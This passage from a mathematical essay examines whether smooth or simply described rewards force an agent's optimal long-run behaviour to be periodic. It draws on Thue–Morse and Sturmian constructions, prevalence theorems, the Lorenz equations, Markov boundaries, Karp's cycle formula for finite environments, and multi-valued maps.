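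δ(N² − p²) / (4pN).

The shorter cycle falls short by at most 2Lδ/p per step. The δ cancels when we compare the two cycles, and the shorter one does better whenever ε exceeds 8LN/(N² − p²). Since p is at most N/2, any ε above 11L/N is enough.

If the best cycle has a period of 1,000, a change to the reward with a Lipschitz constant about 1% as large as the reward's can make a different cycle the best. For a period of 100, the figure is 11%. The change has to take a particular form, so an arbitrary error of that size might not change which cycle is best. The calculation shows only that the old cycle is no longer the best, so the new one might also be long.

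Hao and colleagues use a related idea for rewards with random perturbations. For a long cycle to be the best, all its stretches must score nearly the same, because otherwise the agent would do better by closing the best stretch into a loop. When the two halves of a cycle visit different blocks of symbols, a random perturbation will usually favour one half over the other. A long cycle can avoid this only by visiting the same blocks equally often all the way round, and they show by counting that such cycles can't be very long.

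### How little a short cycle loses

Even when the best behaviour is long or never repeats, short cycles come close to it. For any power τ and every large enough n, some cycle of period at most n stays within n^(−τ) of the orbits along which the corrected reward always equals M(f), by the theorem of Bressaud and Quas from the last section.

On the doubling map, the corrected reward has Lipschitz constant at most 4L, so the cycle's average is at least M(f) − 4L/n^τ. With τ = 3 and n = 100, the cycle would have at most 100 steps and its average would be within 4L/1,000,000 of the best possible, provided that 100 is large enough for that reward. The theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be.

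*Extremal Norms for Fiber Bunched Cocycles* (2018) notes that Bressaud and Quas also showed that this type of bound is essentially the best possible. The shortfall always shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, but for some rewards it does not shrink exponentially.

This suggests that a short loop can be hard for a trained agent to leave even when it isn't optimal. If a 50-step loop already earns 99.9% of the best average reward, training gives the agent very little incentive to look for a 5,000-step behaviour.

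### Random rewards

The Sturmian result covers a family with one parameter, but a reward model has far more freedom. The prevalence theorems deal with random perturbations in infinitely many directions. *Ergodic Optimization and Prevalence* (Bochi, 2015) presents the first of these theorems, which Bochi and Yiwei Zhang proved for sequences of 0s and 1s. The proof works like an election count that stops once the leader can't be overtaken.

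The reward can be written as a sum of layers, where the nth layer depends only on the first n digits. If we keep only the first n layers, the problem is finite. The best cycle passes through each block of n − 1 digits at most once per period, so its period is at most 2^(n−1). For n = 2 the only candidates are 0, 1 and 01, as in the two-digit example earlier. As n goes from 1 to 6, the number of candidates is 2, 3, 6, 19, 179 and 30,166. We then add the random layers one at a time and compare the best cycle with the second best. Once the gap between them is larger than anything the remaining layers could contribute, the best cycle is also best for the full reward. Bochi and Zhang showed that, with probability one, this happens after finitely many layers.

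Because the number of candidates grows so fast, Bochi and Zhang had to assume that the influence of later digits shrinks much faster than any exponential rate. A Lipschitz reward for the digit-writing agent only needs that influence to halve with each further digit, so the assumption excludes most Lipschitz rewards. Bochi's computer experiments suggested that the assumption was stronger than necessary, since the leader's margin seemed to shrink only like a power of 1/n. Ding, Li and Zhang later weakened the assumption, and the 2026 theorem of Hao, Koval and Li covers all Lipschitz rewards on subshifts of finite type.

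*Typicality of periodic optimization over an expanding circle map* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2025) proves prevalence for the circle when both the map and the reward are real analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. It also confirms Hunt and Ott's conjecture for expanding circle maps in close to its original form. For a typical such map and a typical family of smooth rewards with finitely many parameters, almost every choice of parameters gives a single cycle. Most of the argument would work for expanding maps in more dimensions, but one step relies on a result about one-dimensional maps, and the last step uses the order of points on a circle.

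The prevalence results therefore cover symbol sequences and the circle. The symbolic theorem does not automatically carry over to other chaotic systems, even though we can encode the states of many of them as sequences, because neighbouring states can have very different codes. On the circle, 0111… and 1000… are both binary expansions of 1/2, but a random perturbation of rewards on sequences will usually give them different values. The resulting reward jumps at 1/2, so we can conclude little about smooth rewards on the circle from the theorem for sequences.

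The theorem applies more naturally to an agent that writes text from a fixed vocabulary, because the agent's states are sequences of symbols and Hao and colleagues allow any finite alphabet. Even for this agent, the theorem shows that the best behaviour is almost surely a cycle but does not bound the cycle's period.

### The dispute over the Lorenz equations

The maps so far move in discrete steps. The Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection in a heated fluid, have three variables that change continuously. Their solutions usually follow a butterfly-shaped chaotic attractor, circling one wing for a while and then the other. An unstable fixed point lies at the centre of each wing, where the fluid would keep turning at a constant rate.

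Zoldi and Greenside challenged Hunt and Ott in 1997 using 718 unstable cycles of these equations, including every cycle with a period of up to 6 time units. The reward was the rate at which the fluid carries heat upwards. Ordinary chaotic motion averages 2.68, and one of the long cycles that exceed this average, with a period of 9.82, reaches 2.750. The two fixed points have a higher reward, 2.93, but they lie outside the attractor, so no cycle on the attractor can match them.

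The long cycles score well because they spend most of their time near one of the fixed points, where heat transport is high. Longer cycles can stay there for longer, and cycles of this kind can be arbitrarily long, so there may be no best one.

Yang, Hunt and Ott (2000) then extended the conjecture to systems that change continuously. A chaotic attractor in such a system can contain unstable steady states as well as cycles, and they found that a steady state is often optimal. They kept the claim that short periods are typically optimal, but found that longer ones can be optimal when the system is close to a *crisis*, a parameter value at which the attractor suddenly changes.

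Long cycles are not especially good in general. In *Sensitivity of long periodic orbits of chaotic systems*, Lasagna (2020) computed thousands of cycles at least a hundred times longer than the shortest ones, for the Lorenz equations and for a model of a spatially extended chaotic system. As the period grew, the averages along these cycles approached those of ordinary chaotic motion, much as the average of many dice rolls approaches 3.5. A long cycle therefore has to be unusual to be the best, and the ones that Zoldi and Greenside found are unusual because they stay near one very good state.

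I therefore think the Lorenz example is evidence against the claim that the best period is short, but hardly any evidence against the claim that the best behaviour is repetitive. An agent on one of these cycles would repeatedly circle the same fixed point, with an occasional excursion.

### Many dimensions

Describing the state of a robot or a game may take hundreds of numbers. Contreras's theorem holds in any dimension, as do the results for reversible systems, so the best behaviour is still typically a cycle. But the experiments above use systems with at most three dimensions, and we should expect longer periods in larger spaces.

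The proofs build cycles out of near-returns, and in a large space an orbit may take a very long time to come back. Suppose an orbit spreads evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. It spends a share ε^d of its time in any cube inside it with sides of length ε, so the average wait between visits is (1/ε)^d steps. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10, that is ten billion steps, or more than thirty years for an agent that takes ten steps a second.

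The number of candidates is also much larger. De Lima and Caldas estimate that the number of periodic points of their oscillator map grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each extra step of the period. For the doubling map, the factor is about 2. For ten copies of the doubling map run side by side, it is about 1,000. About 800 trillion starting points then return to themselves after five steps, which is too many for the brute-force search that worked on the circle.

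The guarantee that long cycles are fragile also weakens in higher dimensions. On a circle, a given point can have only two neighbours from the old cycle, but in d dimensions the number of possible neighbours grows exponentially with d. For d copies of the doubling map, the same calculation guarantees only that a change of about 32L/N^(1/d) is enough to replace a cycle of period N as the best one. When d is 10, this is smaller than L only for periods above about 10¹⁵. Another argument might give a stronger guarantee, but this one no longer gives any reason to expect short periods.

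However, the estimate of return times assumes an orbit that visits the whole state space, and the best behaviour under a smooth reward usually doesn't. A fixed point returns after one step in any number of dimensions. The orbit of the Fibonacci word never repeats, but it comes back within 1/2,048 of its starting point after 8 steps, whereas a random sequence of digits would take about 2,048 steps on average. The return time depends on the size of the region that the best behaviour visits, which can be tiny even when the state space is enormous.

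An example with independent parts shows both effects. Several copies of the doubling map run side by side, and the reward is a sum of waves, one for each copy, each with its own value of θ. The agent can earn the most reward only by putting every copy on its own best cycle. If those cycles have periods 3, 4, 5, 7 and 11, the whole system returns to its starting state only after 3 × 4 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 4,620 steps.

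If we choose each θ at random, one copy has a 46% chance of a best period of 1 or 2. For ten copies, the chance that the whole system has such a short period is 0.46¹⁰, or about 4 in 10,000. So Hunt and Ott's finding about short periods does not hold in ten dimensions in this example, even though each copy behaves exactly as they predicted. The complete state would take thousands of steps to repeat, although any one copy repeats within a few steps.

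Real rewards rarely split into independent parts. A reward for tidiness might depend on how the cup, the shelf and the robot's arm are placed relative to each other. Such links could force the parts to repeat with the same period, or make the best cycle longer and harder to recognise. The theorems don't establish which is more common.

A large vocabulary has much the same effect as a large number of dimensions. If a reward depends only on the last n symbols and there are q possible symbols, the best cycle has a period of at most q^(n−1). For n = 3, that limit is 4 steps with two symbols and 2.5 billion steps with a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

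### When "periodic" says nothing

A digital system has finitely many states, so if its dynamics and the agent's policy are deterministic, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle from then on. This is true for every reward, smooth or not, so we can't learn anything about the reward just from knowing that a digital agent's behaviour is eventually periodic.

The doubling map gives an extreme example of a loop caused by the way a computer stores numbers. It usually stores a random number between 0 and 1 with at most 53 binary digits. Each doubling removes one digit, so after at most 53 steps the simulated orbit reaches 0 and stays there. This happens even under the reward −cos 2πx, which is lowest at 0.

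In most digital environments, the guaranteed repetition comes far too late to matter. A state of ten 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰ possible values, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, and an orbit could in principle visit a large share of them before repeating.

We therefore have to compare the period with the number of steps the agent takes. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an agent on the cycle 01 repeats it 500 times, while the agent with five hands on its clock completes less than a quarter of its cycle.

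## Smooth rewards that uniquely favour non-repeating behaviour

Cosine waves contradict the strong form of the claim only at isolated values of θ and only with Sturmian sequences. A simple method gives many more counterexamples, including some whose best behaviour has positive entropy.

### Rewarding closeness to a set

Choose a closed set K of states that T maps onto itself, so that an orbit starting in K never leaves. Suppose that K carries only one invariant measure, μ. Now define the reward as

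f(x) = −(distance from x to K).

Moving a distance d changes the distance to K by at most d, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Since f is 0 on K and negative everywhere else, no behaviour can average more than 0. The average of f under an invariant measure is 0 only if all the measure's weight lies in K. Since μ is the only invariant measure on K, it is the unique maximizing measure.

This argument doesn't depend on chaos and works in any number of dimensions. It also works for flatter rewards. Multiplying f by 0.001 gives a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.001 without changing which behaviour is best, so no limit on the Lipschitz constant can by itself force the best behaviour to repeat. Rewards of this form appear in Jenkinson's survey, where Chazottes and Hochman use them on sequences of 0s and 1s for a different purpose.

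If K is a cycle, the recipe rewards that cycle. To refute the strong form, we need a set K whose only invariant measure is not periodic.

### The Thue–Morse sequence

Start with 0 and repeatedly replace each 0 by 01 and each 1 by 10. The result is the Thue–Morse sequence,

0110100110010110…

No block of digits occurs three times in a row in the Thue–Morse sequence, so the sequence never becomes periodic. Let K, the Morse shift, be the set of all infinite sequences whose finite blocks all occur in the Thue–Morse sequence. K has only one invariant measure, so each block has the same frequency in every sequence in K. For example, 01 and 10 each make up a third of neighbouring pairs, and 00 and 11 each make up a sixth.

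As in the two-digit example, sequences that agree on exactly their first n digits are 1/2ⁿ apart. The reward is therefore −1/2ⁿ, where n is the length of the longest opening stretch of the agent's sequence that occurs in the Thue–Morse sequence. For example, 00 occurs there but 000 does not, so an agent that writes 0 forever gets −1/4 at each step. Only the Morse behaviour has an average reward of 0.

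Some short cycles earn almost as much reward, though. The table gives the average reward for repeating the first 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 digits of the Thue–Morse sequence.

| Repeated block | Period | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 01 | 2 | −0.0625 |
| 0110 | 4 | −0.0059 |
| 01101001 | 8 | −0.000057 |
| 0110100110010110 | 16 | −0.0000000074 |

The Thue–Morse sequence beats the 16-step loop by less than a hundred-millionth of a point per step. That difference refutes the strong form, but a training process would hardly ever detect it.

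The Morse behaviour's lead is also fragile. Suppose we subtract 0.1 times the distance to the cycle 0110 from the reward. The cycle still averages −0.0059. But a third of the states in the Morse behaviour begin with 010 or 101, which never occur in the cycle, and each of these states is 1/4 away from it. The Morse behaviour therefore loses at least 0.1 × 1/3 × 1/4, or about 0.0083, and its average falls below the cycle's. Yuan and Hunt proved that, for expanding maps, if a non-periodic measure maximizes a Lipschitz reward, then an arbitrarily small change to the reward, in both value and slope, can stop it from doing so.

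### Winners with positive entropy

The Morse behaviour is still simple in some ways. It has zero entropy, and only 28 of the 1,024 possible blocks of ten digits ever occur. But the recipe can also produce less orderly behaviour, even though it requires K to have a single invariant measure. Mathematicians once believed that such systems must have zero entropy, according to *On the interplay between measurable and topological dynamics*, but Furstenberg, and later Hahn and Katznelson, found counterexamples. In the early 1970s, Robert Jewett and Wolfgang Krieger then proved that systems with only one invariant measure can reproduce nearly any kind of random behaviour.

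Their theorem concerns *ergodic* measures, which are invariant measures that are not mixtures of two others. Spending half of the runs in one cycle and half in another is a mixture. As stated in *Measuring Complexity in Cantor Dynamics* (2016), the theorem is that every ergodic system, apart from those that put positive probability on a single state, is isomorphic to one on a compact space in which every orbit is dense and there is only one invariant measure. Two systems are isomorphic if, after discarding states of total probability zero, we can match their states one to one in a way that preserves probabilities and takes each state's successor to its partner's successor. Isomorphic systems have the same entropy.

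*On the Jewett-Krieger theorem for amenable groups* (2025) describes Alain Rosenthal's result that if a system has entropy h less than log(k − 2), there is a closed set of sequences of k symbols whose only invariant measure is isomorphic to that system. Fair coin flips have entropy log 2, so there is such a set K for them with five symbols. If an agent can write any of the five symbols at each step and its reward is minus the distance to K, then its unique best behaviour never repeats and produces one bit of new information per step.

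This behaviour differs from literal coin flipping, because isomorphism preserves entropy but not the frequencies of particular blocks. A sequence of coin flips can contain any share of heads, and a run of a thousand heads will eventually turn up. In K, every sequence has the same block frequencies, and any block that occurs comes back within a bounded number of steps. *The Jewett-Krieger Construction for Tilings* (2009) applies the same idea to a crystal with randomly placed impurities. The resulting tilings are aperiodic and have positive entropy, but they are "repetitive" in the technical sense that every local pattern recurs within a bounded distance. An agent that followed K would also be repetitive in that sense, although its next symbol couldn't be reliably predicted from its past.

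A reward can be smoother than Lipschitz, even infinitely differentiable, and still have a unique winner with positive entropy. Reading the five symbols as digits in base 5 turns K into a closed set on the circle, with T(x) = 5x modulo 1. The distance to K has corners, but we can replace it with an infinitely differentiable function whose maxima are exactly the points of K, because such a function exists for every closed set on the circle.

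However, Gao and Shen (2022) prove in *Low complexity of optimizing measures over an expanding circle map* that if the expanding circle map and the reward are both real analytic, meaning that each equals a power series near every point, then every maximizing measure has zero entropy. The only exception is a reward that is a constant plus a coboundary, for which all behaviours tie. To prove this, they study the infinite pasts that can lead to each state along the best orbits. Near any given point, at most two pasts can each lead to infinitely many of these states, which leaves too few pasts for positive entropy.

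Gao and Shen also show that for typical infinitely differentiable rewards on such maps, the best behaviour has zero entropy, so the example with five symbols is exceptional. But behaviour with zero entropy can still be non-repeating. For example, cosine waves are real analytic, and for a few of them the best behaviour is Sturmian and never repeats.

### Behaviour that visits every region

In the usual chaotic systems, no Lipschitz reward can single out a behaviour that visits every region. Suppose that T is expanding or Anosov, that it is transitive (some orbit visits every region), and that it has more than one invariant measure. If a behaviour that visits every region maximizes a Lipschitz reward, then the reward is a constant plus a coboundary, so every other behaviour does equally well.

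This follows from the Mañé lemma, because the corrected reward equals M(f) wherever the best behaviour goes, and therefore everywhere. Jenkinson notes that the rewards for which this can happen form a closed subspace of the Lipschitz functions, and the rest form an open dense set.

Fair coin flipping, for example, produces every finite block of digits sooner or later, so it visits every region of the space of sequences. If it is optimal for a Lipschitz reward on future digits, then so is writing 0 for ever, so no such reward can make coin flipping the only optimum.

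Behaviour that visits nearly every region can be the unique best behaviour, but only by a small margin. For the doubling map, the corrected reward has a Lipschitz constant of at most 4L. If every state is within a distance δ of the states that the best behaviour visits, the corrected reward is at least M(f) − 4Lδ everywhere, and so is the average for every behaviour. If L is 1 and δ is 0.001, even the worst behaviour is within 0.004 of the best average.

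One example is a reward for closeness to a cycle of about a million binary digits that contains every block of 20 digits exactly once. Only the cycle earns the highest reward, and it is hard to tell from coin flips. But any sequence agrees with some state of the cycle for at least 20 digits, so no behaviour falls more than about a millionth of a point per step short of the cycle's reward. A smooth reward can give varied behaviour a large advantage only if that behaviour avoids a substantial part of the state space.

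#### What continuity allows

Without the limit on slope, the restriction disappears. Jenkinson proved that for every continuous map of a compact metric space, every ergodic measure is the unique maximizing measure of some continuous function. A non-ergodic invariant measure can't be a unique maximizer, because it is a mixture of two other invariant measures, and if the mixture is maximizing, both of them are too.

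*Ergodic Optimization and Rotation Sets* (Pavez-Molina, 2020) sets out the proof, which treats invariant measures as points of a convex set. The ergodic measures are its extreme points, those that do not lie between two others. To make one of them the unique optimum, we need a linear function that is higher there than at every other point of the set. Some convex sets have extreme points for which no such function exists. In a region shaped like a running track, the point where a straight side meets a curved end is extreme, but any linear function that is highest there is equally high along the whole straight side, because the only line that touches the region at that point runs along that side. Jenkinson showed that this problem does not arise for the set of invariant measures, which is a simplex (a generalised triangle). The last step is to show that the linear function is the average of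 some continuous reward.

Fair coin flipping can be the only optimum for a continuous reward, but that reward can't be Lipschitz because its slopes must be unbounded. *Maximizing Families and Typical Periodic Optimization for Almost Additive Sequences* (Zhang, Chen and Zhou, 2026) explains why this does not conflict with the theorems on cycles. Those theorems treat two rewards as close only if their slopes are also close, and a uniqueness result does not establish whether the optimum is periodic.

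### Rewards with a short description

The other sense in which a learned reward might be "simple" is that it has a short description. This also limits the best behaviour, but in a different way from smoothness.

Suppose a short program computes the digit-writing agent's reward, we know a bound on the reward's Lipschitz constant L, and the reward has only one maximizing measure. Then a slightly longer program can compute that measure's statistics to any accuracy. It could work as follows.

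1. Choose a number n and treat the frequencies of the 2ⁿ blocks of n digits as unknowns.
2. Require the frequencies to be at least 0, to add up to 1, and to be consistent with a shift by one digit. (For example, the blocks 01 and 10 must be equally common.)
3. Find the highest possible average reward. The first n digits determine the reward to within L/2ⁿ, so this gives M(f) to a similar accuracy.
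4. Among the frequencies that could still achieve M(f), given that error, find the largest and smallest possible frequency of whichever block is of interest.
5. Increase n and repeat until the two values are close enough.

The range shrinks to a single number because there is only one maximizing measure. The search code is the same length for every reward, so nearly all the length of the program comes from the reward. Similar reasoning applies to other systems if a short program also computes the dynamics and we can compute M(f) to any accuracy. The calculation might take a very long time, but that doesn't lengthen the description.

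The result does not imply that the behaviour is periodic. The Thue–Morse reward takes only a few lines of code, and the behaviour it favours never settles into a repeating cycle. A short program can also define a cycle of the first million binary digits of π, and rewarding closeness to that cycle uniquely favours behaviour with a period of a million.

A short description of the statistics also doesn't give a short description of each trajectory. Fair coin flipping has very simple statistics, since every block of n flips has frequency 1/2ⁿ. Yet nearly every sequence of a thousand flips takes about a thousand bits to write down, because there are far fewer short descriptions than sequences. The same gap appears whenever the behaviour that maximises the reward has positive entropy.

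If the reward is closeness to a set K with positive entropy, all sequences in K are equally good, and most have no short description. But some do have one if a short program can list the blocks allowed in K. For instance, an agent could always write the lowest symbol allowed next. So even when the optimal statistics have positive entropy, an agent can get the best average reward with a short deterministic rule.

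The limit holds only if the maximizing measure is unique. For example, a constant reward has about the shortest description possible, but every behaviour is optimal for it, including those that no program can describe.

### Systems where cycles are scarce or costly

In the expanding systems above, a non-periodic winner is an exception that a small change to the reward can remove. In other systems, the dynamics themselves can prevent cycles from winning.

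An irrational rotation has no cycles, and adding chaos doesn't necessarily create any. If we run the doubling map alongside an irrational rotation, the doubling map is as chaotic as it is alone, but the rotation never returns to an earlier value, so the complete state never repeats, whatever the reward.

Having some cycles does not guarantee typical periodic optimization either. Huang and colleagues show that the statistics of cycles must come arbitrarily close to those of every ergodic measure. If some ergodic behaviour has no cycles near it, a reward can favour that behaviour by a margin that no small change to the reward will overcome.

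Sometimes the failure is only a technicality. For the maps x ↦ βx modulo 1 on an interval, typical periodic optimization holds for almost every β above 1 but fails for a countable dense set of values. According to Hao and colleagues, it fails in these cases because a would-be cycle passes through the point 1, which the map never reaches. If we change the map so that every nonzero point it sends to 0 goes to 1 instead, the missing cycle exists and typical periodic optimization holds.

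### The Markov boundary

For systems of symbol sequences, Huang and colleagues have identified exactly where a robust non-periodic winner could be. Suppose rules determine which sequences are allowed, and we see a short block from the middle of one. The symbols that may come next can depend on unseen symbols before the block.

In a sofic shift, a machine with finitely many internal states can track which continuations are permitted. For the shift in which runs of 0s between 1s must have even length, it only needs to store whether the current run's length is odd or even. So across all blocks, there are only finitely many different sets of permitted continuations.

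Now suppose that the length of each run of 0s must be a perfect square. If we see only 00000, we don't know how long the run already is. The next 1 can come at different times depending on that length, so there are infinitely many possible lists of continuations. A block that includes a 1 doesn't have this problem, because we can count the 0s from there.

The *Markov boundary*, which Klaus Thomsen introduced in 2006, consists of the allowed sequences in which every finite block leaves infinitely many possibilities. In the example with perfect squares, its only member is 000… A shift space has an empty Markov boundary exactly when it is sofic.

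Huang and colleagues prove that for a typical Lipschitz reward, the best behaviour is either a single cycle or lies inside the Markov boundary. Sofic shifts have no Markov boundary, so they have typical periodic optimization. The shift with perfect squares also has it, because the only behaviour in its boundary is to write 0 forever, which is a cycle. More generally, if the boundary has typical periodic optimization, so does the whole space.

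### A non-periodic winner that survives small changes

Having cycles close to every possible behaviour is not enough to guarantee typical periodic optimization. Huang and colleagues settled this previously open question with an example built on the Thue–Morse sequence.

They add a third symbol, which we can write as 2, to serve as a marker. Between one marker and the next, the agent must copy the opening of the Thue–Morse sequence for a number of digits that is a power of two. An allowed sequence might begin

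0110 2 01 2 01101001 2 …

The agent can choose a different length each time. Limits of the resulting sequences are also allowed, including the sequences in the Morse shift, which have no markers. The system's Markov boundary is exactly the Morse shift. The system has many cycles, and their statistics come arbitrarily close to those of every invariant measure.

The reward is again minus the distance to the Morse shift, so the Morse behaviour is the only optimal one. On unrestricted sequences, changing the reward by a function with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 was enough to make the cycle 0110 score higher than the Morse behaviour. Here, with the same distance, no change with a Lipschitz constant below 1/3 can make any cycle score higher.

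Every cycle now has to include a marker. A state that begins with 2 is at distance 1 from the Morse shift, so the agent loses a full point for each marker. A change to the reward can make a cycle score higher than non-repeating behaviour only if it makes up for that loss.

It can't, because what happens between the markers is too similar to the Morse behaviour. The Thue–Morse sequence splits into stretches of 2ⁿ digits, each made of the same two halves in one order or the other, so we can pair the states in a copied stretch with nearby states in any of these stretches. The distances between paired states add up to at most 2, however long the stretch is, and the marker adds at most 1. A change with Lipschitz constant c can therefore improve the cycle's total, relative to the Morse behaviour, by at most 3c for each marker. If c is below 1/3, this gain is less than the point lost.

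Long cycles are still nearly optimal. An agent that copies a long opening, writes one marker and starts again loses about two points per cycle, so its loss per step becomes tiny as the cycle gets longer. But the most that the cycle can gain per step from a change to the reward shrinks at the same rate, so the cycle never becomes optimal.

The weak form of the claim therefore fails for this system, because no periodic behaviour is optimal for any reward in an open set of smooth rewards. The example took careful construction, and many less contrived shift spaces do have typical periodic optimization. The optimal behaviour in this example also has zero entropy, so the example contradicts typical periodicity but is consistent with Bochi's broader conjecture that optimal behaviour in chaotic systems typically has low complexity.

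## Agents that choose, and environments with no way back

So far the agent has chosen only where to start, because the map T fixes everything that follows. This doesn't restrict the agent that writes digits, since choosing x means choosing every digit in advance. But a robot has several actions in each state, which lead to different next states, and some of its steps may be impossible to undo.

### Finite environments

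If an environment has finitely many states and every action has a predictable result, we can draw it as a graph in which each action is an arrow labelled with its reward. A *simple cycle* is a closed route that visits no state twice before it returns to its start. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (Tranos and Proutiere, 2021) proves that some simple cycle in such a graph always earns the highest average reward.

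Suppose a robot moves between a hall, a kitchen and a study. Going from hall to kitchen earns 4 points, kitchen to hall 0, kitchen to study 3, and study to hall 2. The route hall, kitchen, hall, kitchen, study, hall earns 13 points in five steps, or 2.6 per step. It returns to the hall after two steps, so we can cut it there into two simple cycles. The first takes two steps and averages 2 points per step, and the second takes three steps and averages 3. The average for the whole route is a weighted mean of the averages for its cycles, so at least one cycle does at least as well as the whole route. The same argument works for any closed route. If a route never closes, we can cut out cycles as they form, and the leftover part always has fewer steps than there are states, so it doesn't affect the long-run average.

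In these environments, repetition follows from having finitely many states and a reward that adds up step by step. The proof doesn't use smoothness or chaos, and a simple cycle would still be best if the rewards were random numbers. (Every reward on a finite set of states is Lipschitz, because distinct states are at least some fixed distance apart, but L can be very large.) A rougher reward model would therefore not remove the repetition.

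Karp (1978) found a fast way to compute the best average without listing the cycles, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states. Karp minimised a cost, and *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives the version for maximising a reward. Suppose there are n states and each can reach every other. Fix a starting state, and let D(l, v) be the highest total reward on any route of exactly l steps from there to the state v. Then the best average is

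the maximum, over v, of the minimum, over l from 0 to n − 1, of ( D(n, v) − D(l, v) ) / (n − l),

where we skip any l or v for which no such route exists. For the robot, starting in the hall, the values of D are as follows.

| Steps l | Hall | Kitchen | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 | none | 4 | none |
| 2 | 4 | none | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | none |

For the hall, the candidates are (9 − 0)/3 = 3 and (9 − 4)/1 = 5, and the smaller is 3. For the kitchen, the only candidate is (8 − 4)/2 = 2. The larger of these two results is 3, which is the average for the cycle through all three rooms.

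Subtracting the best average from every reward shows why the formula works. The best cycle then totals 0, and no cycle totals more. Going round a cycle therefore never raises a route's total, so the best route to any state needs fewer than n steps, and no route of n steps can have a higher total. This means the minimum in the formula is never above 0. It equals 0 for some state, because an agent can take a best route to the optimal cycle and then keep going round it without loss. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of arrows.

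"Simple" here means only that no state repeats within a lap. If the environment allows a cycle that visits every state once, and only steps along that cycle receive reward, the best cycle has as many steps as there are states. The same theorem gives the limit of q^(n−1) on the period for an agent that writes symbols, from the section on cycle length, when the states are blocks of n − 1 symbols.

The best cycle is also stable in a stronger sense than on the doubling map. If it beats every other simple cycle by a margin m, it stays the best when every reward changes by less than m/2, however jagged the change is. If we add an independent random amount to the reward on each arrow, two simple cycles tie with probability zero.

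### Standing still

If the reward depends only on the state, and the agent can stay in any state, the best behaviour is to go to the highest-scoring state and remain there. Its average reward is then the maximum of f, which no other behaviour can exceed. A smooth reward and a jagged one with the same peak give the same result. On the doubling map, the reward −cos 2πx had a longer best cycle only because the map forced the agent away from the peak.

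This helps narrow down the cause when the household robot carries its cup back and forth. If the reward depends only on states, a robot that can stand still would do at least as well by standing still in the better of the two positions. So if it keeps moving, and the two positions don't score exactly the same, either the robot gets reward for the movement itself (for example, for putting something away) or training has not found the best behaviour.

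Training can easily miss the behaviour with the best average reward. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) studies a classic algorithm, Howard's policy iteration. Each round, the algorithm calculates how much the current policy earns from every state, then switches every state at once to the action that looks best given those values. Zhong and Ye construct environments with N states, at most four actions per state and no traps, in which the number of rounds needed to reach the best average from even one state grows exponentially with N. The policy works through its settings like a binary counter. The rewards in these environments have about N binary digits, and the algorithm is fast if the rewards are whole numbers no larger than a fixed power of N. A more cautious rule, which changes only the single action with the largest improvement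 in each round, finds the best average in polynomial time.

But any deterministic policy in a finite deterministic environment ends up in a cycle, so even a badly trained agent does so here. Poor training changes which cycle we see, so a suboptimal loop is not evidence that the reward model scores that loop above the alternatives.

### Several successors in an infinite space

The cutting argument requires an orbit to return exactly to an earlier state, which may never happen in an infinite space. To handle choice in such spaces, Jenkinson and colleagues let T be *multi-valued*, so that T(x) is a set of possible next states. They call a measure invariant if the share of time it assigns to each set A of states is at most the share it assigns to the states from which the agent can reach A in one step.

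The same four mathematicians developed a general theory of ergodic optimization for multi-valued systems in 2025. They prove a Mañé lemma for systems that are expanding and *open*, which means that if x can lead to y, then every state close to y has a predecessor close to x. The correction term V now has to work for every choice. For each state x and each possible successor y,

f(x) + V(x) − V(y) ≤ M(f).

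The reasoning about surplus over par still applies, because any past that leads to x can be extended by one step to reach each of x's successors.

Adding a branch to the doubling map shows how much an agent can gain from the extra choice. The states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the agent can move from x to 2x, 2x − 1/2 or 2x − 1, as long as the result is also between 0 and 1. The first and last of these branches make up the ordinary doubling map. The added branch, 2x − 1/2, is available from states between 1/4 and 3/4, and it maps 1/2 to itself.

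| Reward | Best cycle for the doubling map | Average | Best cycle with the third branch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −cos 2πx | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.500 | 1/2 | 1.000 |
| sin 2πx | 1/15, 2/15, 4/15, 8/15 | 0.484 | 1/6, 1/3 | 0.866 |

Under the cosine reward, the agent can now stay at the peak. Under the sine reward it can't, because the peak is at 1/4, which leads only to 0 or 1/2, but it can alternate between two good states on either side of the peak.

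No behaviour averages more than 0.866 under the sine reward. Let a be the angle between 0° and 90° whose sine is |sin 2πx|. Whichever branch the agent takes, the next angle is the smaller of 2a and 180° − 2a, since the extra half-turn changes only the sign, so it is at most 180° − 2a. Averaging this bound along an orbit gives a mean angle of at most 60°. The sine curve rises and bends downwards between 0° and 90°, so the average of the sines is at most the sine of the mean angle, which is at most sin 60°, or 0.866.

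Giving the agent more choices can't lower the best average score, because every old orbit is still available. In both cases here it also shortened the best cycle, but that isn't a general rule, because a new branch could just as well complete a long cycle of high-scoring states.

Jenkinson and three co-authors conjecture that periodic winners are typical for Lipschitz rewards in these multi-valued systems too. Their uniqueness theorem covers multi-valued systems, and ties are rare there as well. But whether the unique winner is usually a cycle still seems to be an open question in December 2026. The 2026 theorems of Huang and colleagues and of Hao and colleagues are about single-valued maps. Hao and colleagues expect their approach to work far beyond symbol sequences but leave other settings to later work. *Periodic Shadowing for Set-Valued Maps* (2026) supplies a related tool. It shows that,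 in multi-valued systems that separate nearby orbits, true cycles follow approximate cycles if true orbits follow all approximate orbits.

We cannot deduce the conjecture from Contreras's theorem just by treating the agent's entire sequence of choices as a single state. In the three-branch example, we can write each choice as a digit, 0, ½ or 1, and the system becomes an ordinary map that deletes the first digit. The conclusion of Contreras's theorem then holds for an open dense set of rewards on these sequences. But the sequences ½, 0, 0, 0… and 0, 1, 0, 0… both describe an agent that starts at 1/4, so a reward on states must have the same value on both. Rewards that satisfy every condition of this kind form a thin slice of the rewards on sequences, which an open dense set can miss completely.

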